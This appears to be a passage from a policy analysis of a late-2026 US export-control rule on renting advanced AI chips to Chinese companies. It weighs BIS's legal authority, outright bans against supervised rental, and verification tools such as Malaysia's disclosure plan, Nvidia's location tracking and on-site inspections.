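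Nvidia seems to have used a similar figure. In November 2026, shortly before BIS released the rule, the company told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. This is stricter than BIS's test in that it adds all Chinese customers together. But it offers little protection under the new rule, since an operator with 10,000 H100s could follow Nvidia's instruction and still rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese company, more than six times the new threshold.

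The wording of the 2023 rule gives some support to BIS's reading. As quoted by National Law Review, the rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. When a data center buys chips after signing up one Chinese customer to rent them, as Indosat reportedly did with INF Tech, it is natural to say that the chips are for that customer. On this view, the new document only explains what the 2023 rule already meant.

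The objection is that nobody could have known this at the time. BIS had advised since 2009 that computing capacity is a service outside its regulations. When it issued the 2023 rule, it was asking the public what to do about cloud computing, which suggests it had not yet acted. The 50 percent figure comes from BIS's new interpretation, so a company in 2024 had no reason to think it mattered whether a Chinese customer provided 45 or 55 percent of its revenue. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data centers "contestable", and those statements conflict with Legal 500's account of the earlier law. The objection seems strongest for ordinary rentals that happened to grow past half of a company's revenue, and weakest for data centers built for a single Chinese customer.

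Guidance that BIS issued earlier in 2026 can support either side. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS told exporters the headquarters-based requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and remained in force after BIS stopped enforcing that rule. Companies were therefore on notice that the 2023 provision still applied. But BIS also said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using their chips if their activities were consistent with the regulations. An operator with a Chinese customer could easily have taken that as permission to continue, although BIS had not said the rental itself was lawful.

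Companies therefore have to decide whether to report themselves. A voluntary report usually counts in a company's favour if BIS later imposes a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that may not have been a violation, since no court has confirmed BIS's interpretation. A company that stays silent keeps its legal argument but may lose leniency if BIS is right. Applying for a license can rule out silence, because a data center that asks for permission to continue serving a Chinese customer has to tell BIS about that customer.

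### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS may not have the power to enforce everything in the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to go further by regulating a service, and one that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies.

The strength of this objection to BIS's power depends on whether the hardware moves. The objection is weak when a server maker ships new chips to Norway, because that is an actual export or reexport, and BIS has long made licenses for these depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. It is stronger when a data center starts renting chips it already has to a restricted company, since no hardware moves. BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use, but renting capacity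 to a new customer is very different from the usual case of someone diverting a machine from a civilian factory to a military one.

BIS's legal case is weakest when a data center continues a rental from before November 2026. The chips haven't moved, and the customer and use are the same. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift. The threat to deny licenses for future shipments to the data center may get around this problem, because BIS clearly can deny them whether or not the existing rental broke any law.

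BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would expand BIS's authority to cover remote access by foreign persons to items under the export regulations. BIS's critics argue that it would not have needed the bill if it already had this authority. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, if only to avoid lawsuits.

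The bill would probably also let BIS restrict rentals from data centers in the United States, which the new rule can't do. It would give BIS power over remote access, and chips in the United States are subject to the export regulations even before anyone exports them. BIS could then restrict rentals from Virginia as well as Norway, but this would impose costs on American cloud companies that the current rule doesn't.

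The Senate had not passed the bill when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Data centers need their licenses about six weeks later.

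## Supervised rental as an alternative to a ban, and what can be checked abroad

The November 2026 rule becomes a ban on large rentals if BIS refuses nearly every application to rent large numbers of advanced chips to restricted companies, but a system of supervised rental if BIS approves many of them with conditions on who uses the chips and for what. Researchers recommended a similar system to BIS in 2023. Whether supervised rental would work depends largely on what anyone can check in a data center outside the United States.

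### Why rental is easier to control than a sale

A company that sells a chip cannot control how the buyer uses it, whereas a cloud provider keeps the chip and can cut off the customer at any time. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) bases its case for supervised rental on this difference. A few advanced chips would add little to what Chinese companies already have, but a buyer can combine chips from many small purchases into a large cluster, so rules on sales have to be broad. A rule on rental can target the customers who use the most computing power, because providers already measure each customer's use for billing.

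They advised BIS not to bar Chinese customers as a group, and made four recommendations:

- Require cloud providers to identify customers above a compute threshold, initially 10^26 operations.
- Stop US providers from supplying that much compute to companies on the Entity List. Extend the restriction to other customers if tests of new models reveal a serious danger.
- Monitor use below the threshold. Providers would report every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region, and would share information on customers approaching the threshold.
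- Persuade other governments to adopt similar rules, so that customers and providers don't simply move.

The regional totals are meant as an early warning. A sudden rise in small rentals by Chinese companies could mean that a developer was splitting a training run, or that companies were sending minor jobs abroad to free up chips at home for training.

Much of this plan relied on Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report safety test results to the government. Heim and Egan expected US developers to build each new generation of models first, so the government would learn of any new danger before a Chinese customer could rent enough compute to reproduce it. The order has since been revoked, so a government adopting the plan today would need another source of warnings.

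The plan would also have allowed much larger unlicensed rentals than BIS now does. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta is well above the November threshold. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it would need about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations. Under the 2023 plan, INF Tech could have used the cluster for most of that time before the main restrictions applied.

CSET also advised against a ban in its January 2024 comment, because the October 2023 rule had already dealt with what CSET saw as the greatest danger, Chinese-headquartered providers with data centers outside China. It thought Chinese regulators might be more relaxed about data transfers to these providers than to foreign ones. The allegations about Megaspeed show that a seller may not know whether a provider's ultimate parent is Chinese, which makes the rule less reliable.

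CSET described two controls that BIS could use, separately or together, if it still wanted to act. The first would bar every user in China from renting advanced chips. The second would bar the rental of any chips, but only for military users and companies on the Entity List. CSET also noted that a control could instead require providers to report how much compute Chinese customers were using, which would help the US government measure China's progress in AI.

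### The case for a ban

The simplest argument for a ban is consistency. If the US government won't let a company buy 2,000 chips because of what it could do with them, it has little reason to let the company use the same chips over the internet. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), BIS calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

Advocates of a ban add that large rentals go toward models that compete with American ones or serve the Chinese military. The claim about competition has good support. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia because they need computing power to compete with the United States in training models. ByteDance and Moonshot AI, which sought some of the largest known rentals, both develop competing models.

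There is much less evidence of direct military use. None of the rental contracts described earlier has a known military customer, and CSET expected organisations doing military work to avoid foreign providers because of the risk of espionage.

But rented chips can help a military project even if none of its work runs on them. Suppose a Chinese company moves its chatbot to 10,000 rented chips in Malaysia and then rents out its own chips in China to a weapons laboratory. The provider in Malaysia could inspect every job on its machines and find only a chatbot. Heim and Egan wanted to detect this effect with their regional totals, and it is the best argument against relying on supervision of what customers run. A cap on how much Chinese companies may rent in total would limit the effect, but a condition that forbids certain uses would not.

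How much this matters depends on whether Chinese military projects lack chips that commercial companies could give up. If military projects already get chips first, renting mainly helps the commercial companies, and the case for a ban rests on economic and technological competition.

### Where the demand would go

Critics of a ban expect Chinese customers to turn to providers and chips that the United States doesn't control. CSET made this argument about restricting American cloud providers. In early 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about two-thirds of the cloud market, and no other country had a comparable restriction, so foreign competitors would have gained any business the American companies lost.

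The November rule avoids much of this problem because it applies to the hardware. A provider in Thailand or Norway can't use new Nvidia chips to take over a large Chinese customer unless someone gets a license. Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold, and The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes that they can still lease data centers in the United States. Otherwise, they need chips made without controlled American technology, which in practice are mostly Chinese.

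Displacement to Chinese chips is therefore the more serious objection. CSET expected a ban to help Chinese chip designers because a large user base gives a designer experience and attracts software developers. Nvidia made a similar argument in a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, saying that if the world's clouds run on foreign chips, the models and applications built on them will be foreign too. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells the chips. Nevertheless, by the end of November it supported legislation to give the new rule a firmer legal basis.

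Early market reports show disruption but not yet such a shift. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that rental prices for the B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month, and that sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of chips meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Asian providers were offering their servers to American companies instead. The price drop suggests that Chinese demand was large enough to affect the market, but it doesn't show what those customers are using now. It also suggests that the rule benefits everyone else, who can rent the same chips for less.

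Analysts have mostly forecast where companies will build. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth* reports that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have about 5.5 gigawatts of operating data center capacity, or 7 to 9 percent of the world's total. DBS, a Singaporean bank, thinks investment could shift to places and operators with fewer regulatory hurdles. The brokerage CGS International expects large American cloud companies to benefit, and an analyst at Macquarie expects "a slowdown, not a halt". Shifting investment from Malaysia to another country would hurt Malaysia but would not help restricted companies avoid the rule, because the remote-access license is needed everywhere outside the United States.

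The same article quotes a lawyer, Cristina Brayton-Lewis, who expects some projects to obtain licenses with potentially burdensome conditions. Such conditions are the most obvious way to introduce supervised rental without a new law. BIS could require a data center to limit a customer's capacity, report its use, or allow inspections, and could deny the data center further chips if it didn't comply.

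### What a license condition would require

Suppose BIS allows a Malaysian data center to rent 2,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai, on condition that the company uses them only to run a finished chatbot. To enforce this, someone has to verify that the chips are still in Malaysia, that the Shanghai company is the real user, that it has no more than 2,000 chips, and that it isn't training a model. The table shows how each available check would help.

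| Check | Where the chips are | Who uses them | How much computing power | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's customer review | Planned location | As the data center reports it | Planned capacity | As the customer states it |
| Malaysia's planned disclosure | Importing site | Ministry is still collecting this | Number of controlled chips | No |
| Location tracking | Yes | No | Number of tracked chips | No |
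| Nvidia's 50 percent limit | No | Whether customers are Chinese | Only as a share | No |
| Physical inspection | Yes | Only from records | Yes, at the time of the visit | No |

The last column is nearly empty, but the cloud provider could fill some of it with the measurements described earlier, which can often distinguish training a model from running one. BIS would then be relying on a foreign company to report on one of its best customers, so BIS would want the right to examine the raw data.

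### Customer reviews by suppliers

Under the November rule, chip sellers are expected to review a customer before the sale, when they can still refuse to deliver. The review can reveal that a data center has a large Chinese customer, or that its operator can't explain who the data center's customers are.

It is much less useful a year later, when the data center may have different customers. If a Chinese customer rents through an intermediary, the seller may receive complete and accurate records that name only the intermediary.

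The reviews also burden customers who have nothing to do with China. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, says that customers who had already passed screening and background checks now have to go through another layer of compliance. He supports the additional safeguards but worries that they will cast suspicion on a whole region.

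### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know who is behind each data center and where it is. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, a practice the plan is mainly meant to stop.

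Comparing a data center's declared chip count with its power draw could reveal that chips are missing. An analyst at S&P Global Ratings, quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, equates the US threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to about one megawatt of contracted power. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, so each chip accounts for roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment. A site that declared 7,500 H100s should therefore draw around 10 megawatts when they are all busy. If it draws only 3 megawatts for months, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

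A normal electricity bill is much weaker evidence, because other equipment could be using the power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that variation in the chips' power draw and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. Johari had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. The model also matters for the US rule, because 500 declared chips could total 7.9 million TPP if they are H100s, which is below the US threshold, or 27 million if they are B300s, more than twice the threshold.

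The disclosure would cover only chips subject to US export controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers but was collecting them. Operators had never had to disclose such details, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

Some data center operators may not know who is using the chips in their buildings. In a *colocation* arrangement, the operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and a tenant installs its own chips. If the tenant rents those chips to someone else, the operator has no contract with the user. A disclosure law would therefore have to cover tenants as well as operators, because the tenants can identify the customers.

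Malaysia's government expects to present its data center bill to parliament in 2027, while existing providers need their US licenses by mid-February. Until the bill becomes law, Malaysia can use its Strategic Trade Act of 2010 and rules from July 2025 on the export and transit of American AI chips. Those rules cover chips that leave the country, so they would not normally apply to a rental to a Chinese company.

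### Tracking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users. The Standard reported in early December 2026 that several lawmakers wanted to attach such proposals to the annual defense bill.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets operators prove the identity and location of their chips during a BIS audit. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and by the time of the announcement it covered more than 100,000 data center chips, less than three times the 36,000 that ByteDance alone planned to rent in Malaysia.

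According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses readings from the servers and the delay in their communications. The delay is useful because no signal travels faster than light, and signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from Singapore to a chip in Shanghai and back takes at least 38 milliseconds:

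2 × 3,800 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 38 milliseconds

If the chip's reply reaches Singapore in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out Shanghai. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network also causes delays. A 500-kilometre radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so telling countries apart requires a faster reply or measurements from several places.

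Tracking would be most useful against diversion. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* describes a Bloomberg report that found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Location software, if it worked, would probably have raised an alarm when the servers first connected from Shanghai or when they stopped responding from Malaysia.

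The same software would have found nothing unusual about INF Tech's rental. The 2,300 chips were in Jakarta, where their Indonesian owner said they were, while the customer was in Shanghai. Location data doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. The Chip Security Act would therefore do little about remote access unless chipmakers also had to collect information about users, which would make them responsible for monitoring their customers' customers.

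Fleet Intelligence also monitors the condition of the chips, and Rahman and Tajdari's experiments suggest that ordinary chip readings can reveal whether a customer is training a model. In principle, an operator could use the readings to show that it was complying with a license. But Nvidia has announced the requirement only as a way to verify identity and location, and cloud customers would have good reason to object if a chipmaker started classifying their work.

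Nvidia also has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties for providers that don't install the software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its most effective penalty would be to stop selling to them. Earlier in November, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

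### Nvidia's limits on Chinese customers

Nvidia's sales policy became stricter during November 2026. Nvidia told data centers to do 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese companies, but this applied only to future contracts. Two weeks after the Financial Times reported that instruction, two unnamed people told CNBC that Nvidia would not sell chips to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*.

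Like the earlier instruction, this limit shows whether a data center depends on Chinese customers, but not how much computing power they have. The share can fall when a provider buys more chips for other customers, even if its Chinese customers keep the same computing power. Nvidia would have to rely mostly on the provider's own figures, since the policy has no announced method for checking them.

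By 26 November, some sellers had reportedly gone much further, refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A complete refusal is easier to apply than a percentage limit because the seller only has to check for any Chinese customer, without calculating shares. It also protects the seller from uncertainty over which customers BIS will add together.

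But the refusal covers many rentals that the US rule permits. A Chinese company that rents 50 H100s would be using less than a tenth of the threshold, and larger rentals are lawful with a license. If sellers keep to this policy, a data center may be unable to buy the chips for a supervised rental even after BIS approves it. The US government would also lose the information about Chinese projects that CSET hoped to obtain from providers. BIS could encourage sellers to relax the policy by publishing clear license conditions and confirming that a seller who relies on a license in good faith will not face penalties.

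### Who can inspect a foreign data center

Records and software still leave some questions that only a visit can answer, for instance whether the servers on a list exist. An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If a data center claims to have 2,000 chips and 200 of them are missing, an inspector who looks for 30 serial numbers chosen at random has about a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone:

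1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

If only 20 chips are missing, the chance of detecting at least one missing chip falls to 26 percent, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent. Sampling therefore exposes large diversions well, provided the inspector has a reliable list of serial numbers. Malaysia could make these inspections much easier by including serial numbers in its disclosure law.

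The limiting factor is the number of inspectors. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are operating. An officer who completed one inspection a week would need more than a year to visit those 55 once, and more than two years if all 117 opened. Many of these sites don't have large numbers of AI chips, so customs records could shorten the list considerably. But the same officer might also be responsible for neighbouring countries, and the US rule on remote access applies to data centers worldwide. With a handful of officers abroad, BIS could investigate suspicious sites and make some random visits, but it couldn't inspect every site regularly.

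Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. This adds inspectors at no cost to the government, and the company knows its hardware better than anyone. But Nvidia also earns money from the customers it inspects, so BIS would need to repeat some of the inspections to know how far it can trust the results.

A visit would reveal even less about remote users than about hardware. An inspector who finds all 2,000 chips running in Johor still has to read the contracts, payment records and access logs to learn who is using them. US officials need the consent of the operator or the host government to enter the building or see those records. Johari has said US authorities can ask Malaysia's government for confirmation, but his ministry can't confirm who the customers are until it has collected that information.

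A license could solve part of this problem, because BIS can require the operator to open its records and premises as a condition of serving a restricted company. BIS has no such agreement with a data center that never applies. If it refuses nearly all applications, it will have few licensed rentals to supervise, but it will have to look for unlicensed ones among operators that have not agreed to inspection.
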